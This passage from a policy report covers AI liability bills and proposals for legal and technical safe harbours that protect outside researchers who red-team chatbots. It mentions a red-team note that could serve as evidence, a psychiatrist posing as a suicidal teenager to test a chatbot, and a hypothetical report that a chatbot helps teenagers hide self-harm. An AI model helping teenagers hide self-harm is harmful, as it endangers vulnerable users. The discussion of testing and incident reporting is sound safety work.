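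The RISE Act would not affect the invented case or the ChatGPT suits by families whose relatives used the chatbot on their own. It went to a Senate committee in June 2025 and doesn't appear to have moved since. The law firm Steptoe (2026) tracks selected AI bills and listed only one as enacted by August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. Eleven other AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

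Other federal proposals deal mainly with reporting. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The draft Great American AI Act includes confidential reporting mechanisms, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A family could still ask for the developer's copy of a report, as with incident reports under California's SB 53, unless Congress added a privilege.

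Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on a software vendor's news page, describes a White House task force urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, which would reduce fines but not damages. By contrast, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

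In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have gone further than the RISE Act, but it doesn't appear to have become law. As introduced in 2025, it would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence to personal injury suits. Under that version, the parents could have obtained and used the red-team note but still lost if the developer had a valid certificate when the boy died. The main safeguard would have been the certifier's willingness to ask for notes like this one and to withdraw the certificate from a developer that withheld them, but a certifier that depends on developers' fees might be reluctant to do either.

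### Protecting outside testers

Outside researchers who test chatbots face a different problem, because the developer can block their access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies' terms of service prohibit most tests of sensitive flaws, and that some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. Researchers may respond by choosing less sensitive subjects or telling only a few colleagues what they found. The evidence for these responses is informal, drawn from conversations among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues. A developer could suspend the account of a psychiatrist who poses as a suicidal teenager, as Andrew Clark did in the study that Florida cites against OpenAI.

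The paper proposes that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its published rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend the researcher's account. It can carry out this second promise either by letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance or by offering a transparent appeal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to federal policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress encourages such protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

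Companies have adopted parts of this. In 2024 Anthropic began paying invited researchers to find attacks that broadly defeat its safeguards, with a focus on weapons and hacking. In January HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI testing that any company can adopt. According to CyberScoop, it builds on a four-year-old Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's safe harbour for security research excludes bad-faith work such as extortion. It is unclear how many large chatbot developers have adopted the AI version. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with METR and other evaluators in the autumn cover chosen organisations, but not a psychiatrist with an ordinary account.

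Injured people lose nothing under these promises, because the developer gives up only its own claims against the tester. They may gain a good deal, because testers' reports can become evidence. If a researcher reports that a chatbot helps teenagers hide self-harm, there is a dated warning that the company received, and a family can ask both the researcher and the company for a copy. The risk is that a developer that writes the reporting rules could demand silence until it has fixed the flaw, then take years to fix it. Security researchers have dealt with this by setting a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.
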